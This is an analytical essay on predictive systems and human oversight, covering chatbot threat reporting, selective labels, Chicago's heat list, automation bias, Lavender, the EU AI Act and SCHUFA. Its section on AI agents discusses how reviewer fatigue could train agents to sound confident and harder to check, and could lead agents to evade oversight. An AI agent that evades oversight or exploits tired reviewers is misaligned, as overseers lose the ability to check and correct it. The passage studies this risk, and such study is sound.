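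A company's incentive to monitor conversations would depend heavily on whether a duty to act covered only what it knows or also what it ought to know. If only actual knowledge counts, a company can protect itself by not looking, and one that monitors carefully takes on more legal risk. If a company must also answer for what it should have noticed, it has a reason to search everyone's conversations, even though there is no settled professional standard for what counts as a warning.

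The easiest duty to defend would be a narrow one that requires a company to take reasonable steps to protect others when its own trained reviewers conclude that a user poses a serious danger to them. Under this rule, the outcome in Tumbler Ridge would depend on whether reviewers reached that conclusion, which the parties dispute. The plaintiffs claim that two employees considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. The rule would also have to require companies to keep records, since they would otherwise have a reason to discourage reviewers from writing down their conclusions.

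### What Canada's bill would require

The Canadian government's *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) proposes new rules for chatbots but no express duty to tell the police. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. The government could add further measures by regulation, and the bill's wording seems broad enough to allow a reporting rule.

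The bill would require companies to submit a plan to a new Digital Safety Commission describing their criteria, "if any", for notifying the police. The plan would also have to give the number of notifications, the agencies notified and the circumstances. The public version would leave out the circumstances and anything that could prejudice a criminal investigation. Companies would have to disclose more than the single total OpenAI gave, but the bill does not specifically require them to report how many referrals were groundless or what happened to the people concerned. Regulations could add that requirement.

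*Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion article in The Epoch Times, argues that companies will probably treat the disclosure rules as encouragement to pass on private chats that the police would otherwise need a judge's permission to see. A company could comply by reporting that it had no criteria and had made no referrals, but that answer would be very hard to defend after an attack. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill and the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, lists freedom of expression and protection from unreasonable searches among the rights the bill engages.

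The bill passed its second reading in the House of Commons on 29 October. According to Pollak in *Ottawa’s online bill would regulate U.S. platforms*, it was still before a Commons committee in early December, and Marc Miller, the culture minister, had said he would consider "reasonable" changes. It must still pass the remaining stages in the House and the Senate.

### Why blame lowers the threshold

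When a company fails to report a user who later kills someone, the victims and the date are known, and the warning in the chat log may look obvious in hindsight. Bereaved families can sue, and journalists will investigate. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that, before the September suits, NPR had counted more than 30 lawsuits against AI companies over suicides, mass shootings and other harms involving chatbot users. A false alarm attracts much less attention. The person reported may never learn why the police came, may be too embarrassed to talk about it, and can't prove that she would never have hurt anyone.

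A company that is penalized only for the cases it misses therefore has the same reason as the fictional bank to set its threshold too low. Josh Dehaas of the Canadian Constitution Foundation made a similar argument about online speech when he testified on Bill C-34. He warned that heavy penalties would give companies every reason to remove controversial but lawful material, according to Rebel News' *Liberal online safety bill puts new regulator at centre of free speech*.

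Hindsight adds to the pressure, because after the attack lawyers had good reason to study Van Rootselaar's account and little reason to study those of people who wrote similar things and hurt nobody. But judging OpenAI's decision of June 2025 requires looking at those other accounts too. If OpenAI had banned 1,000 very similar accounts and one user went on to kill, its staff could hardly have known which one would, although referring all 1,000 might still have been right. If it had banned only five, its decision would be much harder to excuse.

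The families can reply that the missed cases are deaths, which cannot be undone, whereas the police can apologise to someone they questioned for no reason. Suppose 2 out of 200 referrals prevent a killing and the other 198 lead to an unpleasant conversation with an officer. Most people would accept that trade-off, and a company that refused would be giving far too much weight to the embarrassment of the people questioned.

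Blame may also correct an existing bias towards doing nothing. The fictional bank loses its own money when it misses a fraud, so it has a reason to act even before anyone sues. Without lawsuits or bad publicity, OpenAI would lose little if it failed to report a user who then killed someone, while referrals would take up staff time and could alarm customers who value their privacy. Such a company may set its threshold for reporting too high. The September suits allege that OpenAI's executives put its image ahead of safety. If that is true, liability would make the company give more weight to possible deaths when it decides whether to report a user.

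These are good arguments for a threshold below "credible and imminent planning", but how far below depends on what a referral achieves and what it does to innocent people. Poddar killed Tarasoff even though the police had received a warning about him. False alarms can also do lasting damage, for example if a frightened teenager stops seeking help or an encounter with armed police turns violent. A low threshold is easy to defend if officers only talk to the person referred, but to search her home or detain her they need evidence much closer to what OpenAI required in June 2025.

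## Why pre-emptive action is hard to check afterwards

Suppose the police visit one of the roughly 200 people OpenAI reported in the third quarter of 2026, and no attack follows. The visit may have prevented a killing, or it may have frightened someone who would never have hurt anyone, and the police file could look much the same either way. The fictional bank has the same problem whenever it freezes an account because of a forecast. Nobody can observe what the furniture seller would have done if her account had stayed open, so a false alarm looks just like a success. Statisticians call what would have happened a counterfactual.

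This makes it hard to hold the bank to account. The seller can't clear herself, and the bank can't prove that it stopped a fraud. If a regulator asks how many freezes were justified, the bank can produce the customers' scores, but it also needs evidence that those scores were right. An investigation sometimes finds evidence of a planned fraud, such as messages from criminals who had recruited a customer, but proof that a customer had no such plans is much harder to find.

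Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, work out which mistakes would come to light if parole boards replaced COMPAS with a new algorithm. If a board releases a prisoner on the new algorithm's recommendation, when COMPAS would have recommended against it, and he commits a serious crime, someone will investigate and blame the new algorithm. But if the board keeps a prisoner in jail whom it would have released under COMPAS, nobody learns whether he would have offended. They therefore expect almost all the news about the new algorithm to be bad, even if it is more accurate. They suggest giving parole boards both recommendations, so that crimes the new algorithm would have prevented also come to light. That wouldn't identify prisoners who stay in jail because both algorithms wrongly recommended against release.

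### Outcomes only for people left alone

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, named the problem that arises when decisions determine which outcomes get recorded. A label is a recorded outcome that a model learns from, such as whether a defendant returned to court. Courts have that label only for defendants whom judges released, and judges don't release people at random.

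In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering this problem while advising a company that made very small loans. When the model rejected an applicant whom a loan officer had approved, he could check the repayment records. When the model approved someone whom the officer had rejected, there were no repayment records to check. The lender could therefore identify loans it should not have made, but not applicants it had wrongly rejected.

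The fictional bank would know far less than the earlier table shows. Under the strict threshold, it freezes 1,599 accounts and sees 400 frauds among the 998,401 it leaves open. It can't tell from those figures how many of the frozen customers were fraudsters. Anything from none to all of them is possible, so the system's precision could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and the base rate of fraud anywhere from 0.04% to 0.2%.

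Retraining the model on these records can make the problem worse. If the bank counts every frozen account as fraud, the model learns to treat every freeze as correct. If it counts them all as honest, the model learns to treat the patterns that triggered the freezes as harmless. If it leaves them out, the model has the least data on the customers it rates as highest risk.

Doctors treating patients after cardiac arrest face a similar problem. If they withdraw life support because they expect no recovery, the patient's death will seem to confirm their forecast. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) warns that statistical corrections for the missing outcomes are hard to justify, because which outcomes are missing depends on the same judgements the model is meant to support, and possibly on things doctors noticed at the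 bedside but did not record.

### Police records that follow the patrols

A police force that sends officers where it expects crime sees some results, but its choice of where to send them affects what it sees. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of red and black balls. Red balls stand for crimes recorded in district A and black balls for crimes recorded in district B. Each day the force draws a ball, sends its one officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the force adds another ball of that colour.

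Suppose an officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on any day in either district, but old records give the urn six red balls for district A and four black balls for district B. Over 100 days, the officer will on average spend 60 days in A and find six crimes, and spend 40 days in B and find four. The urn will then hold twelve red balls and eight black, so A will still appear to have 60% of the crime, and more data will not correct the mistake. An early run of luck can also shift the share permanently, and it could easily settle at 45% or 75%.

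Ensign and colleagues prove that if the true rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, B will receive practically all the patrols in the very long run. With ten balls of each colour at the start, and ignoring random variation, it would take roughly 30,000 recorded crimes for B to receive twice as many patrols as A.

Residents' crime reports weaken the loop, because they reach the police wherever officers are patrolling. If reports match the true crime rates and count as much as officers' discoveries, the model's formula gives A 46.4% of the patrols in the long run, close to its proper share of 47.6%. The danger is therefore greatest for offences such as drug possession, which the police mostly discover themselves. Ensign and colleagues show that police can remove the loop by changing the data they feed into the software. In the example, dividing crimes by patrol days shows that both areas have the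 same rate, since six in 60 and four in 40 are both 10%.

### Forecasts that change behaviour

A forecast can also change the behaviour it describes. If the bank responds by checking suspicious transfers more strictly, some criminals will go elsewhere, and fraud will fall below the forecast. Juan Perdomo and colleagues study this effect in *Performative Prediction* (2020).

Suppose that 12% of a group of customers would commit fraud if the bank ignored them. The bank makes its checks stricter as its forecast rises, and each percentage point in the forecast lowers the actual rate by half a point. The bank forecasts 12% and observes 6%. It retrains the model, forecasts 6%, relaxes its checks and observes 9%. The next forecasts are 9%, 7.5% and 8.25%, and they settle at 8%, where the forecast matches the outcome.

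A model is performatively stable when it is the best model for the behaviour that its own use produces:

θₛ = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(*z*; θ)], with *z* drawn from D(θₛ)

Here θ is the model's settings, *z* is a customer's data and conduct, and ℓ is the size of the model's error. D(θₛ) is the pattern of data and conduct that results when the bank uses settings θₛ. The formula gives the settings with the smallest average error on that pattern. Retraining reliably reaches a stable point only under certain conditions, including that changes in the model do not affect behaviour too strongly. In the example, if each extra point in the forecast lowered fraud by more than one point, the forecasts would swing further apart with each retraining.

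At the stable point, the bank could show a regulator a forecast of 8% and a fraud rate of 8%. This record would look perfect, but it would not reveal that the rate would have been 12% without the checks.

A stable model can be far from the best one available to the organisation using it, as Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber*. For example, a lender might charge more interest when it forecasts more defaults. If 4% of its customers would default anyway, and each percentage point in the forecast adds 0.6 points to the default rate, a forecast of 10% is stable because it comes exactly true. A forecast of 5% would be too low, but only 7% of customers would default.

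### The Chicago list

The "heat list" on which Robert McDaniel reportedly appeared was the Chicago Police Department's Strategic Subject List. *Predictions put into practice*, by the RAND Corporation researchers Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), evaluated the first version of the list. The department put 426 people on it in March 2013. The model behind it estimated who would be killed, not who would kill, by counting each person's links to homicide victims through shared arrests.

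The department would not choose at random whom to list, so the researchers could not run an experiment. It had planned to list the 20 highest scorers in each district and everyone above a fixed score, which would have let the researchers compare people on either side of a cut-off. But some districts had few high scorers, and staff used their discretion in choosing whom to list, so some people left off the list scored as high as people on it.

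The researchers used this overlap to build a comparison group from 17,754 unlisted people who had arrest records and at least one link to a homicide victim. They gave more weight to those who most resembled the listed people in age, arrest history and other respects, which left the statistical equivalent of 273 people. This group's risk scores were still somewhat lower than the listed people's, so the researchers adjusted for that too. They could not adjust for unrecorded reasons that led staff to list one person and not another.

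The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in the chance of being shot or killed over the next year. Only three of Chicago's 405 homicide victims had been on the list. After the list appeared, homicides across the city fell by about four a month, but the researchers found similar falls when they tested false starting dates, so they put the decline down to an existing trend.

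Listed people were, however, 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting. That estimate rests on nine arrests among listed people and five in the matched group. Saunders and colleagues found little sign that the list had provoked shootings. The police told them that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. If that explains the arrests, the list may have helped to solve crimes, or it may have led police to suspect people because they were on it. Either way, a model trained on those arrests would partly be learning from its own earlier output.

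The evaluation also can't show whether the idea was bad or the police carried it out badly. Commanders received almost no guidance on what to do with the names on the list, and most told officers to increase contact with those people. In more than two-thirds of the management presentations the researchers watched, nobody mentioned the list.

In *Patrolling the Future*, Jiao (2020) used court records to compare people in the district that first tried home visits with similar people just across its boundary. Those eligible for the list were 2.07 times as likely to be found not guilty of all charges, and Jiao found no evidence that the list reduced crime. She concludes that the list led to more arrests of innocent people, but the support for this is weak because the study is an undergraduate thesis and an acquittal does not prove innocence.

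The Chicago Police Department kept changing its predictive risk model while RAND was still studying the first version. According to the City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020), the department was already using version 5 when RAND's evaluation appeared, and neither RAND nor the department evaluated versions 2 to 5. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score, though the department had not updated the scores since August 2016. It ended the programme on 1 November 2019.

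### How to recover the missing outcomes

The most direct method is a randomised holdout, in which an organisation leaves a random sample of flagged people alone. Suppose the fictional bank uses the loose threshold and wants to know whether the strict one would be better. The loose threshold flags 9,291 customers that the strict one does not. If the bank leaves a random 500 of them alone, it should see about 16 frauds, which is enough to show that the fraud rate in this group is well below the 10% cut-off. With the costs assumed earlier, those frauds would do about $29,000 of damage, but honest customers and the bank would avoid about $97,000 in costs from wrongful freezes.

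*Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Kapustin and colleagues, 2023) reports a later trial in Chicago with 2,456 men whom an algorithm or people had identified as being at high risk. The trial randomly selected which men were offered an 18-month job, therapy and other support. Researchers could therefore see from the control group what happened to similar men without the offer, including 11 shooting and homicide victimizations for every 100 men.

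A court can't easily release defendants by lottery, but it can randomise which judges' decisions are made with an algorithm's advice. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a trial that did this with the Public Safety Assessment, the pretrial tool discussed earlier. D'Amour explains that such trials can measure whether judges decide better with the advice than without it. They can give only a range for how well the algorithm would do alone, because when a judge detains someone the algorithm would have released, nobody sees how that person would have behaved if released.

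The bank could also compare customers just below its threshold with those just above it. If accounts stay open at a score of 9.9% but are frozen at 10.1%, the customers are nearly identical, so the first group shows roughly what the second would have done had their accounts stayed open. This requires no lottery, but it reveals little about customers with much higher scores. It also fails if staff move people across the line, as they did in Chicago. Researchers can use differences in strictness between judges in a similar way. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) uses such methods to estimate a range for how much misconduct would follow if New York City released every defendant.

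Delaying the action can also provide evidence. The bank could let a customer enter a transfer, hold the money for a few hours and find out where she was sending it. A full freeze would prevent the attempt, so the bank would never get that evidence. Delay works only if the evidence appears quickly, and the Chicago police would have learned little from it about shootings that might happen within a year.

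In shadow running, an organisation lets the software make forecasts but doesn't act on them. The Markup's test of Geolitica was close to an accidental shadow run, because the police in Plainfield rarely used the forecasts. A bank could shadow run its software for a month before it switches on automatic freezes. If its staff are already freezing accounts by hand, though, the bank still won't see what those customers would have done without a freeze. Shadow running also can't show how criminals will adapt once the automatic freezes begin.

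### Whether to leave flagged people alone

A holdout lets the bank learn from frauds it might have stopped. A pensioner who loses her savings in one of those 16 frauds never agreed to be in a study, and the bank's improved statistics don't help her.

But a bank that freezes accounts under an untested rule is already experimenting on its customers. The furniture seller didn't agree to that either, and without a comparison group the bank learns almost nothing from freezing her account. A holdout, in which the bank leaves some flagged accounts unfrozen, is easiest to defend near the threshold, where nobody knows whether freezing does more good than harm. The bank should also reimburse victims in full, exclude customers from the holdout if it has specific evidence against them, and stop the trial if losses pass a set limit.

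Reimbursement can't make up for a death, so if a user has described a credible plan to kill someone, OpenAI should not decide at random whether to call the police, however much it might learn from doing so. It could still test different ways of reviewing doubtful cases.

Chicago's refusal to randomise is harder to defend. The department was already leaving some high-scoring people off the list, partly at its staff's discretion. It could have listed the clearest cases and chosen among the rest by lottery. The same number of people would have been left off, and the department would have had much better evidence about whether being on the list protected people.

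## What a human reviewer can and cannot correct

The fictional bank can use lotteries and comparison groups to estimate how often it is wrong, but they will not get the furniture seller's card working again. The usual proposal for protecting her is to put a human in the loop by requiring an employee to approve each freeze. How much this helps depends on what the employee can find out and is free to do about it.

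### What a reviewer needs

Under the loose threshold, the bank's software picks out 10,890 accounts. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 908 hours. The score covers only the coming days, so the bank would have to finish within about a week, which would take 23 full-time employees. If it assigned only two, they would have about 26 seconds for each account. In a 2025 article from the University of Michigan, the algorithmic fairness researcher Ben Green observes that reviewers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through.

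Proper review could still be well worth its cost. At $40 an hour, 908 hours would cost about $36,000. If the reviewers released 80% of the honest customers and 10% of the fraudsters, they would prevent about $1.6 million of harm from wrongful freezes and let through $162,000 of additional fraud, under the costs assumed earlier. Precision would rise from 8% to 29%.

Reviewers could do this well only if they had information that the model lacks. The furniture seller's file would not show that she is moving house, so an employee would have to call her, which might well take longer than five minutes. The employee would also need to know enough about fraud and the model's weaknesses to judge her answer.

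A human reviewer needs the authority to refuse an automated action. If the allegations in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits are true, OpenAI's reviewers could only advise. Refusing must also be safe for the reviewer. A bank can blame an employee for fraud on an account she released, while a wrongful freeze rarely comes to light. Her safest course is to confirm every freeze, unless the bank checks a sample of both the freezes she confirms and the ones she lifts.

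Even a reviewer with all these advantages can correct only the cases that reach her. She never sees the 100 fraudsters the software missed. Because she looks at one file at a time, she is also unlikely to notice that the threshold is too low or that too many of the files come from the same neighbourhood.

### Automation bias

People tend to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them, which psychologists call automation bias. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 aviation study by Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when they had automation.

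The design of a review can affect how often people correct an automated system's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. A bank therefore encourages its staff to confirm a freeze if confirming takes one click but a release requires a written explanation.

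A recommendation can also change how much evidence people require. In the experiment in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), participants without recommendations were cautious about giving a positive answer, while those who saw recommendations gave one more readily. Experts distinguished the cases better than novices did, but recommendations shifted the experts' standard just as much. Ordinary measures of performance did not reveal the shift. The bank's reviewers could likewise start approving freezes on weaker evidence while their overall accuracy stayed steady.

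In a 2024 study, Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI system's advice. The advice improved the experts' performance overall, but the researchers also found a 7% rate of automation bias, in which wrong advice overturned a correct initial estimate. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), also on pathology, notes that research on time pressure has produced mixed results, perhaps because its effect depends on the task.

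That way of measuring automation bias requires people to form their own view first, but a bank employee looking at a flagged account has usually not done so. In two experiments published in 2024, Ujué Agudo and colleagues asked people to judge defendants with the help of a supposed AI system. Wrong advice reduced their accuracy, particularly when they saw it before making their own judgement.

Review can still be useful. The pathologists did better with the AI system than without it, and most of these participants did short tasks in which a mistake would harm nobody. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions. But the experiments suggest that a reviewer who sees the software's verdict first will catch fewer of its mistakes than one who doesn't.

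### Which recommendations people reject

Reviewers also reject advice, and the way they do so can add bias. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk tool's assessment in bail decisions. Megan Stevenson's 2018 study found that judges adjusted to the tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits. Alex Albright found in 2019 that when the tool rated defendants as a moderate risk, judges were more likely to override its lenient recommendation if the defendant was Black.

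Human reviewers can reduce a racial disparity that an algorithm would produce on its own. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) studied four years of decisions by staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who screen calls about possible child abuse with the help of a risk score. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, its investigation rates for Black and white children would have differed by 20%. The staff's decisions reduced the gap to 9%. In interviews, the staff said they considered a family's whole situation and allowed for factors the algorithm could not take into account.

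Reviewers sometimes override a forecast for reasons other than accuracy. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges in Virginia often sentenced young offenders more leniently than their risk scores suggested. Young people reoffend more, but a judge may think that youth makes someone less blameworthy. Counting overrides cannot show whether reviewers are fixing errors, making them or pursuing a different aim.

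### Green's case against relying on oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies and finds two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect of them. Second, Green argues, the policies therefore make faulty and controversial algorithms seem acceptable without fixing them. An agency that wants to buy a dubious risk score can answer its critics by promising that a person will make the final decision. The promise may allow the agency to adopt a system it would otherwise have had to reject, and if the reviewer then misses the system's errors, the agency and the vendor can blame her.

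Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to give evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would have a chance to review and reject that justification.

The best counterargument is that people sometimes catch the software's mistakes. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, which Green mentions, examined the same child abuse hotline in Allegheny County. A technical fault had caused the software to show staff some incorrect scores. The researchers later calculated the correct scores and compared them with staff decisions. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

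These workers had several advantages that the bank's two hurried employees would lack. They had spoken to the caller, they could look up the family's history, and deciding what to do about calls had been their job before the software arrived. The study is good evidence for keeping people like them in the process, and it shows that Green's first flaw is not universal. It does less to answer his second, because staff who could see that a score did not fit a particular family were still in no position to decide whether the county should be scoring families at all. An agency can accept both findings by keeping the human check but not counting it as a reason to buy the software.

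### The Lavender reports

In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender in the war in Gaza to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. He cited six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the army approved wide use of the system's lists after checking a sample of several hundred people and finding that about 90% belonged to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly checking that the target was a man, since the armed groups had no women in their ranks. The officers said they did not have to examine the underlying intelligence.

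The Israeli military denied this account, saying it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without records of how long officers spent on each target, what they looked at and how many they rejected, and the military has not published them.

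If the officers' account is accurate, a human was in the loop, because a person approved each strike. The check could catch one kind of error, such as a militant's phone that had passed to his wife. It could not catch the misidentification of a man whose name or pattern of communication resembled a militant's, because the officer had neither the time nor the information to tell them apart. An error rate of 10% would mean that about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were there wrongly. Lavender's reported precision was far higher than the fictional bank's 8%, but a strike kills the target, and often people near him, so no later review can correct it. A reviewer who agrees with a system nine times out of ten may also find it hard to stay alert for its errors.

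If the military's account is accurate, the software helped analysts find information, and the analysts made the judgement themselves. Both descriptions fit the phrase "human in the loop", so the phrase alone is no assurance that people made the judgement.

### The person nearest the failure

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, a human operator who barely controlled it can bear the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the technology and its makers. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

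JOLT Digest, a publication of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, pairs this idea with the "liability sponge", a person who takes on legal liability that might otherwise fall on an organisation. It argues that the law cannot expect a person to intervene at the moment a usually reliable system fails, because she is least engaged then. Its example is Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in Indonesia in 2021 and killed all 62 people on board. The system controlling engine thrust had malfunctioned, and the pilots, who were used to it working well, did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes.

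A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how blame can fall on one person. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, while driving itself. Its safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. American accident investigators also criticised Uber, which had reduced the crew from two to one and had not done enough to keep operators attentive. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, since she could have watched the road and braked, but Uber had designed a job that people predictably do badly.

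In Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026), Melanie Fink, a scholar of European law, says that civil servants may be formally accountable for AI-assisted decisions without having the time or understanding to influence them. She describes this as setting the human up for failure.

Work on "meaningful human control" offers one test of whether blame is fair. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls the condition tracing, meaning that a system's behaviour can be traced to a person who understood it and could influence it. A bank employee with 26 seconds for each account does not meet this condition, but the manager who assigned only two people to the work may. As *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* points out, setting up a human check involves many technical design decisions, and the person doing the checking has usually made none of them.

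### Article 14 of the AI Act

European law will require human oversight of many of these systems. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider must enable overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do the following:

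- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar

Article 26 also requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive the second confirmation for police, migration and border authorities.

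The amending regulation of July 2026 left the wording of Article 14 unchanged but postponed its application. The article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing eligibility for public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission can also limit the requirement for some products if other EU rules protect people equally well.

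The Act covers competence and authority better than it covers time and incentives. It sets no maximum caseload and doesn't expressly protect an employee whose manager thinks she overrides the system too often, though a court could read both safeguards into "effectively" and "support". Fink groups the requirements under the overseer's authority, comprehension and working environment, and the last of these leaves room for such a reading. The duty concerning automation bias is weak, because an employee who is fully aware of the bias may still have only 26 seconds to review a case. Verfassungsblog (2025) criticises the Act for presuming "almost superhuman capacities" in overseers and warns that oversight could become an empty shell.

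Regulators may also struggle to enforce the human oversight requirement. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that an inspector can check documentation or cybersecurity against a standard, but that effective human oversight is not suited to the same kind of test. The furniture seller might gain nothing from Article 14 even if her bank were in the EU, because the Act treats credit scoring as high-risk but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud.

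Fink thinks people are poor at checking the accuracy of an algorithm's outputs but better at giving those affected a hearing. If Fink is right, the bank's employee would do the most good by listening to the furniture seller.

### How AI agents wear out their reviewers

An AI agent pursues a goal by planning and taking a series of actions with tools, so its reviewer has far more to check than someone reviewing a score. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing agents erodes the abilities needed to oversee them.

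An agent that writes software may ask its user to approve one step after another, and after many harmless requests she stops reading them closely. The agent also produces plans, reasoning and records of its actions faster than she can follow, so she starts to take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. As she moves from doing the work to watching it, she loses track of the details she would need to step in. Over months she may also lose the skill, and a beginner may never acquire it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, because operators become less prepared for a machine's rare failures as the machine improves.

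Developers may use a reviewer's approvals to train the next version of an agent. If a tired reviewer approves whatever sounds fluent and confident, training will favour agents that sound that way, and these are even harder to check. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility, not as something they have observed. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) raise a related concern that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, could lead agents to evade oversight.

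Sceptics reply that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, or that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions the user has to authorise, and that a tired person will not read a better log. Their argument is plausible, but the evidence that overseeing agents damages people's skills is still limited. Much of it comes from users' own reports or from research on other tasks, including a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot. The evidence for fatigue and shortcuts is stronger than the evidence for lasting harm.

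Some of their remedies would also suit the fictional bank. Reviewers could record their own judgement before they see the software's, take breaks and rotate between tasks. Nobody who gains from an approval should give it. Developers can also reduce the number of approval requests by limiting in advance what an agent may do, which is a form of anticipatory oversight.

The most useful remedy may be to plant known errors among the real cases. The bank can rarely find out whether a real freeze was right, but it could add 100 invented files of honest customers to the queue and count how many its reviewers approve for freezing. If they approve 70, the review is failing, regardless of the bank's policy on human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to evaluate staff. If the bank gave reviewers 26 seconds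 a file and then punished them individually for those 70 mistakes, it would be blaming them for a failure of its own process.

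## Which step is the decision, and who owes reasons and an appeal

A bank will freeze some accounts wrongly, however well it reviews its freezes. The furniture seller will want to know why the bank froze her account and how to get it reopened. The bank can truthfully say that the vendor calculated her score, and the vendor can truthfully say that the bank chose to act on it. If she has rights only against whoever made the decision, each company has a reason to say the other made it.

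The main European rule on the subject is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
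- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give her side of the case and contest the decision. Other articles require it to tell her that it makes automated decisions and to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". All of these duties depend on there being an automated decision and on knowing whose it is.

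### The SCHUFA judgment

The Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in December 2023. *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* (Noguera, 2024) introduces and reprints the judgment. A German woman had been unable to get a loan after SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency, sent the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods, but refused to disclose the factors it had used or their weights, which it said were trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

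She complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in 2020, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision.

The Court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Three conditions had to be met. First, there must be a decision, which the Court read broadly enough to include calculating someone's creditworthiness. Second, the decision must be based solely on automated processing, which nobody disputed in SCHUFA's case. Third, it must affect the person significantly. The score met this condition too, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost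 all cases when the score was low.

The Court also considered what would happen if SCHUFA's scoring did not count as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain it. The lender might have to explain the refusal, but it generally wouldn't have the information to do so, because SCHUFA had kept it. The applicant would have a right to reasons that she could not get from either company. The Court called this a "lacuna in legal protection" and interpreted Article 22 broadly to close it.

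According to Noguera, a bank employee had made the final decision on the loan, and companies had generally assumed that such a step kept them outside Article 22. After the judgment, the human check discussed in the previous section does not take the agency's scoring outside Article 22 if the employee almost always follows the score. The Court also described the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains.

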